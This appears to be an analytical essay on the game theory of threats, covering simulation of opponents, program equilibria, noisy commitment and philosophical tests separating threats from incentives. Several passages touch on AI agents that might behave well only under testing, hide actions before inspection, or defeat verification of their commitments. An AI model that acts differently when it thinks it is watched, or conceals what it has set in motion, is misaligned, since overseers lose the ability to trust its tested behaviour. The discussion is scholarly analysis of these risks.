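Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice gets 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* on average if she trusts blindly. She gets 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates, because she walks out whenever she foresees a defection. The two are equal when 100*d* = 7, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. It gets 150 by defecting if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates. To keep Bobble indifferent, Alice must trust blindly with probability 25/150,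 or 1/6, and simulate with probability 5/6. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble would defect less often, only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. If simulation costs more than $20,000, it can no longer support any trust.

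Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under a technical condition, simulation that takes few resources allows an equilibrium that is better for both players in every game where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. The players may still not reach that equilibrium. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72 per cent of the time, she walks out without simulating, and Bobble has no reason to change strategy.

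### When predicting hurts the predictor

If simulation were worthwhile, the simulator would always use it. The simulated player would then in effect move first, and could choose the action that led to the simulator's reply the simulated player liked best. Economists call a player in this position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such games in 1934. In the trust game, Alice is happy for Bobble to lead, because Bobble leads by being honest. The commitment game, another of the paper's examples, turns out differently. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

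| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does. The row player expects Left and answers with Down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. Suppose instead that she always simulates him. Her best reply to Left is still Down, which gives him 1, but her best reply to Right is Up, which gives him 2. So he commits to Right, and she gets 1 instead of 2.

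She can choose not to simulate, but that doesn't help her once he expects her to do it, because he plays Right and the most she can get against Right is 1. Little changes if simulating slightly lowers her payoff. If it lowers her payoff by 0.2, then in one equilibrium he plays Left 10 per cent of the time, while she simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, and her average payoff is 0.9. The original equilibrium, where she gets 2, still exists, so her loss depends on which of the two equilibria the players expect.

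An agent who can predict her opponent can end up worse off if he knows about this ability, because he changes his behavior in response. Information never has negative value when the opponent's behavior is fixed, and she would gain from being able to predict him in secret.

The political scientist Steven Brams named this effect in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), while studying games between a person and a superior being. In Chicken, each driver ranks the outcomes from 4 (the other swerves) through 3 (both swerve) and 2 (only this driver swerves) to 1 (a crash). An omniscient driver who foresees that the other will go straight can only choose between 2 and 1, so it swerves. The other driver knows this, goes straight and gets 4. The paradox arises only if the opponent knows about the omniscience. Brams found this kind of vulnerability in Chicken and five others of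 the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties.

Brams thought that different rules might help the omniscient player. If both sides can keep changing their choices after the first move, and look far enough ahead, the compromise in which both swerve can be stable. Jordan (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in what Jordan calls normal games. Their disagreement matters less for threats than it might seem, because a payment or a carried-out threat can rarely be undone.

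In the running example, the predictor can lose whether it is the threatener or the target. Suppose the threatener can commit in advance to punishing, and the target to refusing. Suppose also that one of them always predicts the other and then does what is best for itself.

| Who always predicts the other | What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener | The target is set to refuse, so there is no threat | 0 | 0 |
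| The target | The threatener is set to punish, so the target complies | 4 | −4 |

The previous section's case for refusal policies relied on the arrangement in the first row. In the second row, the target's foresight makes it vulnerable, because the threatener can count on the target to notice the commitment and yield. Schelling made the related point that a threat cannot work if the target cannot receive it. A threatener gains nothing by committing if it knows the target will never find out, so a target may do better by deliberately avoiding learning of the commitment.

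The target can count on its advantage in the first row only if the threatener is certain to simulate the target. Suppose simulating lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.1. If everyone expects the target to comply, the threatener has nothing to learn by simulating, so it threatens blindly and gets its 4. In another equilibrium, the threatener simulates 60 per cent of the time and threatens blindly the other 40 per cent, while the target complies 90 per cent of the time. A target that refuses then loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 on average, the same as one that complies. The 40 per cent threshold is the same as for unresponsive threateners, because a threatener that doesn't predict is unresponsive even if it could predict perfectly.

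Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that, for threat games and Chicken in general, paying the simulator to simulate removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator and leaves the one that favours the simulated player. Whether this hurts the simulator depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. In the running example, the threatener loses 4 if the target would otherwise have complied, but nothing if the threatener would never have made the threat.

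An AI that tries to help can create the same problem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an AI tries to help a defender against an attacker. In one of them, the AI learns the defender's type and can announce it publicly before the attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. Once the AI knows the type, it has an incentive to disclose it, so the attacker can't count on the AI to stay silent. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the AI. The AI could avoid this loss if it could commit beforehand to an announcement that reveals nothing about the type.

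### Pure conflict and private information

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the paradox can't occur. The simulator can choose not to simulate and still secure what it had before, so having the option never hurts it and never helps the simulated player. In one example from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, each player picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. The simulator wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With ten numbers, it loses 0.8 per round on average by guessing, but wins 1 every time if it can simulate for free.

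Carrying out a threat hurts both sides, so threats are not zero-sum. Prediction can also hurt both sides. In the paper's example, a man invites a woman to join a startup that would earn each of them 100. She would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password, which he could try to guess. A correct guess would raise his payoff to 200 and cut hers to −10, while a wrong one would send him to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and turn down the invitation, so both would lose the 100.

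A target of threats has a similar problem. It gains if a threatener can see that it would refuse, and it would prefer to reveal nothing else, but a simulation accurate enough to show the refusal might also reveal passwords or what the target most fears losing.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a form of simulation in which the simulator learns the probabilities of the other player's actions, but not which action chance will select. For example, simulating someone who picks a password at random would show only that the password is random. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where privacy matters, the players do better collectively with this weaker simulation than with perfect prediction.

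A refusal policy can also be random. If the threatener can learn only the probability that the target will comply, the target is safe as long as that probability stays below the earlier threshold of one in five. If the threatener can also foresee the result of each random choice, it will threaten exactly when the target would give in.

### What happens when predictions are slightly wrong?

Real observers make mistakes. In theory, a player loses the advantage of committing first if the other player observes its choice with even slight error (Bagwell, 1995, *Commitment and observability in games*).

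The commitment game shows why. Suppose the row player sees the column player's choice for free, but 1 per cent of the time she sees the wrong one. If she were certain that he had chosen Right, she would dismiss any sighting of Left as an error and play Up regardless. He could then switch to Left without changing her play, and get 3 instead of 2. So he cannot be certain to choose Right in any equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the same as when she can't see his choice, and he gets 1.

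Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. They showed that the game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the commitment game with 1 per cent error, the column player can choose Right about 99.5 per cent of the time and Left the rest. When the row player sees Left, the column player has now sometimes really chosen it, and the row player responds with Down about half the time. This deters the column player from choosing Left more often, and he gets about 1.99 on average, almost the full value of the commitment.

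Experiments favour the reply, at least among experienced players. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a test of four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in how reliably the second player could observe the first. The experienced players' results did not support Bagwell's prediction. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies a case closer to paid simulation, in which the second player can spend more to get a more precise signal of the first player's move. He finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

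Bagwell's argument applies to threats when keeping the commitment lowers the committed agent's payoff. Suppose the threatener has to pay 0.5 for a device that would force it to punish refusals. If the target were certain that the threatener had bought the device, it would comply whatever it saw, so the threatener could save the 0.5 by not buying it. Likewise, if threateners were certain that a target would refuse, the target could quietly drop a refusal policy that lowered its payoff. In both cases, an agent keeps its commitment only if the other side has enough doubt to keep checking.

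Noise affects the threatener's choice of victims too. Suppose its predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, and it threatens only the targets it expects to comply. If a share *p* of all targets would comply, its average profit per target is

4 × 0.9*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 3.7*p* − 0.1.

This is positive when *p* is above 1/37, or about 2.7 per cent. Without any prediction, the threatener needs *p* to be above 20 per cent. An imperfect predictor can therefore profit from extortion even when almost everyone refuses. Below 2.7 per cent, more than four in five of the targets it expects to comply would refuse, so it does better to threaten nobody. The earlier calculation, which found that refusing pays when predictions are more than 71 per cent accurate, assumed that threateners act on every prediction. A threatener that also considers how rare compliers are will sometimes disregard its prediction,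 which makes refusers safer than in that calculation.

### A simulator that never carries out a costly threat

The 2023 model's main limit for understanding threats is its assumption that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it has learned. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer adopt this assumption to keep a first analysis simple, and they describe going beyond it as a worthwhile next step. A simulator in this model therefore never carries out a threat at a loss to itself. The model leaves out a threatener that foresees a refusal but threatens anyway to make future targets yield, and a punisher that accepts a loss to uphold a rule. It shows only that prediction protects a target from a threatener who always backs off when it foresees a refusal, not that prediction defeats threats in general.

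The 2024 paper keeps the assumption, but its trust game shows that the gain from predicting can be too small to cover its cost. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either cooperate, earning each of them $20,000, or keep her money. She can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn how likely it is to cooperate. If she finds that it cooperates 84 per cent of the time, she will trust it, because she still gains $800 on average. Bob therefore has no reason to offer a robot that cooperates much more often. But $800 doesn't cover the cost of simulating, so she won't simulate in the first place, and the two are no better off than if she couldn't.

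Alice could solve this problem if she could commit to walking out on any robot that cooperates less than about 95 per cent of the time. That would be a punishment, since she would give up a gain to make Bob behave better, and the model doesn't allow it. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues instead let her trust Bob partly, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it doesn't. She now prefers partial trust to full trust whenever the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, so she would switch without having committed to it. Bob earns much less from partial trust, so he keeps the robot at that level, and Alice gains enough to make simulation worth paying for.

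The simulated player can also exert pressure. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in games where the robot sees Alice's move before acting, letting her learn only its probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both players. The robot can respond tolerably to the one move Bob wants from her and as harshly as possible to every other. This lets Bob push her down to the payoff she could guarantee herself anyway, so she gains nothing by simulating the robot. However, under the theorem the robot may not choose a response if another would be better for both players, so it could not punish a refusal in the running example.

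*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) drops the best-reply assumption by fixing the simulator's policy in advance. The simulator tests an agent, possibly many times, and deploys it only if it behaves as intended in every test. The agent can't tell a test from deployment. An agent that misbehaves one time in ten would pass 20 tests about 12 per cent of the time, and 50 tests about 0.5 per cent of the time. The policy screens out most bad agents and gives an agent with bad aims a reason to behave well most of the time. The only penalty is that the simulator doesn't deploy the agent, which may harm the simulator far less than carrying out a threat would.

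Costly punishment is possible again in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024). Before acting, the players jointly watch a simulation of their own encounter, in which the simulated players may be watching a further simulation, and so on. The paper proves that this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, so players can punish each other for what they saw in the simulation. Any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the running example with a committed threatener, these equilibria include one in which the target pays 4 and one in which nobody makes a threat. But joint simulation needs everyone's consent, and according to the paper, players can be expected to agree only if it leaves all of them better off than their usual way of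 playing. A target that nobody currently threatens would have no reason to join an arrangement in which it ends up paying. Agents that can read each other's programs, as in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), may not need that consent.

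## Can agents that read each other's programs still use threats?

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it picks an action. Researchers have invented this kind of game several times since the 1980s. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) named its solution a program equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so no player could gain by submitting a different one.

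A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz used this fact to propose a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs from earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the deviator gets at most 1. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once.

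This program is fragile because it compares texts and ignores behaviour. If two programmers have the same idea but one types an extra space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", their programs will defect against each other. Cruder textual tests do worse. In a podcast interview, *49* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winner had contained those words and defected anyway.

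### Programs that prove or simulate

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent will do. It could run the opponent's program and copy the result, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead used programs that search for proofs. Each program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, rather than getting stuck in an endless loop, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem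 it can also prove S. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

This argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, the two actions are only labels. By the same reasoning, programs that defect when they find a proof of defection would defect against each other. The method is also limited in practice, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

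Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to simulation and found a simple way to make it stop. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, say 5 per cent, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program and give it this program's code to read.
3. Do whatever the simulated opponent did.

If both players submit this program, each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last and otherwise starts another, so there are (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate. If one player always defects, the other player's program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, and the defector gets an average of 1.15, compared with 3 for cooperating. In general, defecting gains a player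 1 but makes the other program defect with probability 1 − ε, which loses the player 3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as ε is below two thirds.

The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It treats opponents that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely exploit one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether programs built on different principles can cooperate with each other. Suppose one program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so will my opponent". It can prove this about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent's move, so both programs cooperate.

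Oesterheld's program reacts to only one simulated move, and with more than two players its simulations may never end. With three, each program would simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. If ε is 10 per cent, the chance that this process ever ends is at most one in nine. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves the problem with a program that sets the depth of simulation before it simulates anything. The program reads a list of random numbers until it finds one below ε, and counts the numbers before it. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs, including its own, and gives them the same list with the beginning cut off. Their counts are therefore lower, so the process must end.

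As with joint simulation, the result is like a repeated game. Each program sees everything that happened at earlier steps, so it can tell who broke an agreement first and punish that player. A simulated program can't tell how many steps come after its own, so it can't behave well only in simulation.

These programs work best when they all read the same list of random numbers. The paper proves that programs simulating each other with separate lists can't support every outcome that programs comparing each other's texts can. In its example, three pirates, ranked first to third, get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, while a lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. If the first pirate defects, that pirate keeps the 14 unless the other two both hire lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. A first pirate who defects at random three quarters of the time averages more than 10.6,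 because the other two detect the defection in separate simulations and so often fail to both hire lawyers.

### Which outcomes can be equilibria?

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. Payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if they are feasible and give each player at least its minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them on average by each following some strategy, which may be random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulation-based programs with shared random numbers can achieve, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax payoff.

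Both theorems rely on punishment. In Tennenholtz's proof, every player submits the same program, which contains each player's part in the desired outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If all the programs match, each plays its part. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff. No one can gain by deviating, so no program ever carries out the punishment. The punishment could therefore hurt the punisher badly without making the equilibrium less stable. The earlier objection that a threatener wouldn't want to carry out its threat after a refusal doesn't apply, because the program carries it out automatically.

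The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Oesterheld told Filan that "in some sense, almost everything can happen." In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 1. One player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. If the first player tried to cooperate less, the second player's program would always defect and leave the first with 1.

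### The threat game between programs

In the running example, suppose each program outputs a complete plan, which a computer then carries out. The threatener's plan covers whether to threaten and whether to punish a refusal, and the target's plan covers whether to comply with a threat. If the target responds as well as possible, the worst the threatener can do to it is threaten and punish any refusal. The target then complies, so its minimax payoff is −4. The worst the target can do to the threatener is refuse. The threatener can then do no better than to make no threat, so its minimax payoff is 0.

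| What happens if nobody deviates | Threatener gets | Target gets | Possible equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, and the target pays | 4 | −4 | Yes, with the target at its minimax payoff |
| No threat, and the target would refuse one | 0 | 0 | Yes, with the threatener at its minimax payoff |
| Threat half the time, and the target pays | 2 | −2 | Yes |
| Threat half the time; the target refuses half the threats and suffers the harm | 0.75 | −3.5 | Yes |
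| Threat every time, and the target always refuses and suffers the harm | −1 | −10 | No |

In each of the top two rows, one player gets exactly its minimax payoff. Tennenholtz's theorem includes such cases, but the theorem for simulation-based programs doesn't. Neither case needs a folk theorem, because these are the two equilibria found earlier for players who bind themselves in advance, and programs that ignore each other's code can reach both. The equilibrium without threats is weak, because a threatener facing certain refusal would also get 0 by making threats and dropping them.

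Reading code does matter for the two middle rows. In the third, the threatener's program threatens half the time if the target's program is the agreed one, and every time if it isn't. The target's program would refuse every threat if the threatener's program weren't the agreed one. The fourth row is worse for both players than the third, but it is an equilibrium for the same reasons. Actual harm can therefore occur in equilibrium if it is part of the agreed plan, but the extra punishment for deviating never occurs.

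*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) reaches a similar result for players who submit simple rules for choosing an action based on the other player's action. With two players, any combination of actions can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. In the running example, these amounts are again 0 and −4, so paying and peace can both be equilibria.

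In Bastianello and Ismail's framework, two rules that each depend on what the other player would do may not determine the outcome. Suppose the threatener will threaten if and only if the target would comply, and the target will comply if and only if the threatener would threaten. Both rules are satisfied if the threatener threatens and the target pays, but also if the threatener makes no threat and the target would refuse one. The threatener prefers the first outcome and the target prefers the second. Bastianello and Ismail call this a disagreement and assume that it gives both players the worst payoff in the game.

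Oesterheld's small chance of acting without simulating the other program would produce a definite outcome, but that outcome would depend on what the programs do in those rare cases. Suppose that each program simulates the other 95 per cent of the time and applies its rule. If the threatener's program threatens and the target's complies in the remaining 5 per cent, the threatener always threatens and the target always complies. If the threatener's program makes no threat in those cases and the target's refuses, the threatener never threatens. If the threatener's program threatens in those cases and the target's refuses, the threatener threatens about 51 per cent of the time and the target is set to refuse about 51 per cent of the time. The two are independent, so about 26 per cent of encounters end in a refused threat.

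A target has no reason to keep a program that always pays such a threatener. If it switched to one that always refuses, it would be threatened only 5 per cent of the time and lose at most 0.5 on average. Stable extortion, as in the top row of the table, requires a program that threatens every target and punishes refusals. Such a program is just as easy to write as one that never threatens. Transparency therefore permits both extortion and cooperation without favouring either.

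### Sharing secrets on conditions

Code that others can read can expose secrets, as with the startup password earlier. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal private information only to others who have made suitable commitments.

Their main example is a dispute over territory. One country offers the other a share, and they go to war if the other rejects it. Only the country receiving the offer knows whether its army is strong. If the proposer thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country fights. The strong country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also find the weak point in its defences, which is in one of two places. The proposer wouldn't risk a surprise attack on a guess, but it would attack if it knew the right place. The strong country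 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that harms them both.

With conditional disclosure, the country reveals its information only if the proposer has committed to an agreed division and to not exploiting the weak point. If either side commits to anything else, the other punishes it and reveals nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible payoffs can then be an equilibrium if each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it and withhold their own information. These include every efficient outcome, meaning one in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

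They also write a version of Oesterheld's program that can do this. A shared random signal makes all copies stop simulating at the same depth, so the simulations end even with many players. Because the program sometimes cooperates unconditionally, a player may gain slightly by deviating. If the chance of unconditional cooperation is 1 per cent, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

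A target of threats could use such a device to let others inspect it without giving them new ways to harm it, but this wouldn't protect it from extortion. The theorem applies to lopsided divisions of the territory as well as equal ones, as long as each country does at least as well as it would under punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents would still have to coordinate on which outcome to aim for.

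### How could an AI system prove its commitments?

All these results assume that each player can see the program that will control the other's actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent would have to show that the code it shares actually governs its behaviour. Sharing the code might also give away private information before any condition could take effect. They suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its secrets, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box. The copies could report only what the agents' commitments imply, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything else.

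*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay surveying ways advanced AI systems could bind themselves, gives reasons to doubt that they could rely on reading each other's code. Developers now train AI systems more than they design them, and the resulting networks may be as hard for each other to interpret as brains are. Systems might redesign themselves to be more readable if this led to enough profitable agreements. Even then, an agent could have secretly started something before it let others inspect it.

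Some readers of the essay were more optimistic. One suggested that two neural networks could exchange code and run each other in invented situations, such as one with an opportunity for betrayal, without needing to understand how the other works. Another thought that an agent could commit itself to a particular network using a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter, so that others would only need to verify how that network behaves. Simulation-based programs only need to be able to run another agent and see how it behaves, but the tests would have to include situations close enough to the one that matters.

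If agents can't check each other, they could jointly build a much more powerful system to do it. This arbitrator would only verify commitments, and no agent could easily bias it because several had built it together. According to the essay, it might use more resources than the agreements were worth, and it might not be powerful enough, just as researchers still struggle to predict the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons. One reader replied that this comparison may be unfair, because researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. A chain of trust would be less demanding. If one agent trusts a second because they share components, and the second trusts a third because of their shared history, the second can vouch for each to the other.

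An agent can also commit itself by delegating. A manager told to keep a company in the market regardless of profit will respond to rivals' threats differently from an owner who wants the most profit. But rivals must be able to verify the manager's incentives, which may be as hard to read as the owner's. An agent's reputation may also reveal little about how it would handle a very large threat, because an agent that plans to cheat when the stakes are high has good reason to be honest while they are low.

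The simplest commitments are automatic. The essay mentions Soviet nuclear control systems that sensors alone could apparently trigger, so that retaliation would need very little human involvement. Others can understand a device like this without understanding its owner. But it can't represent a complicated agreement or adapt to surprises. Unusual weather has contributed to false alarms that nearly led to launches.

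These differences could make threats harder to prove than promises. Many ways of verifying a commitment require effort from both sides. Two agents that want to trade will make that effort, but a target has little reason to help a threatener show that its threat is real. The essay compares this to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Agents that built an arbitrator together could also forbid its use for extortion. Automatic devices are the main exception, because they are better suited to destruction than to complicated trades.

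This argument about incentives depends on the target being able to avoid the evidence. A target that reads another agent's code to trade with it will also see any threat written there. The target, in turn, has to get the threatener to look at its refusal policy. A public rule may help. Oesterheld told Filan that a policy such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists is in some sense part of a country's source code. But a government, unlike a program, can set the rule aside once a threat has arrived.

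## What separates a threat from an ordinary incentive?

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, an ethical study of threats between states, defines a threat as one person telling another that she will intentionally harm him, or allow harm to come to him, unless he does or refrains from doing something. This definition covers a bank robber, but it also covers a bank that will take a borrower's house if he stops paying his mortgage. An agent that refused everything the definition covers would soon lose its house and perhaps its liberty, so a policy of refusing threats needs a narrower test.

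Three main tests could separate a threat from an ordinary incentive. Under the first, a plan is a threat if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off than never having announced it. Under the second, it is a threat if the speaker would do the harm only in the hope of affecting the target's choice. Under the third, it is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than some baseline, such as having nothing to do with the speaker or being treated fairly.

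Six cases illustrate the differences. A bank repossesses the house of a borrower who stops paying. A landlord evicts a tenant who stops paying. A boulder rolls down a hill towards a driver, who can swerve. Someone pushes another boulder towards the driver, expecting the driver to swerve and leave the road free. A woman tells her husband that she will leave him if he takes a new job, and she means it, because his rival has secretly promised to pay her if she leaves him over it. A state jails thieves.

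### What carrying it out costs the speaker

In the running example, a threatener that punishes a refusal gets −1, but it would have got 0 by never making the threat. The comparison has to be with making no threat rather than with backing down, because a threatener that has bound itself prefers to punish once the target has refused.

Suppose the borrower owes $200,000 and the bank could sell the house for $150,000 after expenses. The bank gains by repossessing whether or not it mentioned the possibility, so it is not making a threat. It has still lost $50,000 compared with never having lent, so the test gives the right answer only if we compare with a bank that keeps quiet about repossession, rather than one that refuses to lend.

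The landlord gains by evicting if someone else will rent the flat. If nobody else wants it, eviction only costs the landlord court fees, so the landlord is making a threat. Similarly, if the state spends $50,000 a year on jailing someone who would otherwise have stolen $10,000 worth of goods, it loses by jailing him unless this deters other people. It might gain by jailing a burglar who would have stolen far more, even if this deters nobody else.

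The cost test is harder to apply when someone has arranged for the harm to come from elsewhere. The wife gains by leaving because the rival pays her, and the boulder has no interests. To get a sensible answer, we have to apply the test to the people who arranged the harm. If the husband takes the job anyway, the rival has to pay the wife and gets nothing in return, and if the driver doesn't swerve, whoever pushed the boulder has wasted the effort.

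A threatener can also change its own costs. Schiller points out in *Is that a threat?* that threats are more credible from a sadist who would enjoy carrying them out, so appearing sadistic can help a threatener. A robber who really enjoys violence loses nothing by hurting those who refuse to pay, so under the cost test he isn't making a threat. That answer is reasonable if he has always been like this, because refusing would not stop him, but it is a poor one if he cultivated the taste to make people pay.

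### Whether the speaker would do it anyway

The influence test can deal with that robber if it also covers earlier steps that someone took to influence people like the target, such as making a payment, setting up a device or changing their own character. The rival would not have paid the wife, and nobody would have pushed the boulder, without the hope of changing someone's behaviour. If the person who pushed the boulder did it because drivers generally swerve, it is a threat to all of them, even if he wasn't thinking of this particular driver.

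The bank, by contrast, would repossess the house even if the borrower had disappeared and would never find out. The landlord would still want the flat for a paying tenant, and the natural boulder would still roll. The state would confine a dangerous burglar even if nobody else ever found out, but it might not jail a thief who was certain never to steal again. Under this test, any part of a criminal sentence that serves only to deter is a threat, whether or not such punishment is worthwhile.

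It can be hard to tell why a speaker is disposed to do harm. A driver, for example, may not know whether someone pushed the boulder. Natural boulders are like the unresponsive threateners discussed earlier, so if they are common enough, the driver does better to swerve every time. This gives threateners a reason to make their threats look like accidents of nature. They can also send someone who has no power to change the terms, as a company does when its customer service staff can only reject complaints.

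It is also unclear how far back in a threatener's history to look. If people have a taste for revenge because it helped their ancestors get their way, the taste exists because of its influence on others, although nobody planned it. Refusing an angry neighbour today will not change that history. The target needs to know whether threateners would be disposed to do less harm if agents like the target refused.

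For Schiller, a threat is an attempt to change the game that speaker and listener are playing, while a warning gives the listener information about the game as it already is. Telling a friend that a rope bridge will break if he crosses it is a warning. In a sinister version, the speaker says he will push his friend off the bridge, and he has believed all along that he would. Schiller finds this harder to classify, partly because the speaker can still decide whether to push. People he informally asked about a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" had mixed opinions.

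In another of Schiller's examples, Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza. This is a threat, but if a bystander, Luke, tells Biggs the same thing, it is a warning, because Luke has no control over the punch. Who speaks matters little to an agent deciding whether to give in. If Wedge would punch Biggs only to influence people, Biggs has as much reason to ignore the threat when he hears of it from Luke as when he hears it from Wedge. The wording also matters little. A parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema may tell a child that if they go, there might be no time for ice cream. This sounds like a warning, but it is a threat if there would be plenty of time.

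### Worse off than what?

*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each outcome with a "default option", which might be what an agent would have done if it were just pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default. In extortion, one side threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it hands something over. The default is needed because the payoffs alone can't separate the two. Haggling over a threat has the same structure as haggling over a price, since in both cases the sides are dividing the gain from avoiding an outcome that is worse for both.

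Philosophers of coercion have used baselines in a similar way. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, Robert Nozick held in 1969 that a threat makes the consequences of a person's actions worse for her than they would be in the "normal and expected course of events". *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* finds that most philosophical work on coercion since then has focused on how the coerced person's situation changes, typically relative to a baseline.

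The answer then depends on the baseline. Before the loan, the borrower had neither the house nor the debt. If the baseline is instead the bank leaving the borrower alone after the first missed payment, the borrower keeps the house without paying any more, and repossession looks like a harm. A baseline of fair treatment avoids this result, since the borrower accepted the terms, but people may disagree about whether the terms were fair.

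*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses two cases that Nozick judged by different baselines. In the first, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to spare him a beating if he does some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick used the moral baseline here. In the second, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Nozick compared this demand with the normal course of events, which makes it a threat. By the moral baseline it is arguably not a threat, if the supplier ought not to be selling the drug at all.

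Nozick also denied that employers coerce workers whose only alternative to a badly paid job is starvation, because the employers act within their rights. Zimmerman (1981) disputes this in *Coercive wage offers*. Both sides could agree on every fact about the worker's options and still disagree about whether the employer's proposal is coercive.

| Case | Does it cost the speaker? | Is it done only for influence? | Is the target worse off than the baseline? |
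|---|---|---|---|
| Repossession | No, if the house is worth taking | No | Not compared with fair terms; yes compared with keeping the house for free |
| Eviction | No, if someone else will rent the flat | No, if someone else will rent the flat | As for repossession |
| Natural boulder | There is no speaker | No | Yes, but nobody is making a demand |
| Pushed boulder | Yes, for the person who pushed it | Yes | Yes |
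| Paid-off spouse | Not for her, but it does for the rival | Yes, on the rival's part | Yes, compared with the rival staying out of it; disputed if she may leave for any reason |
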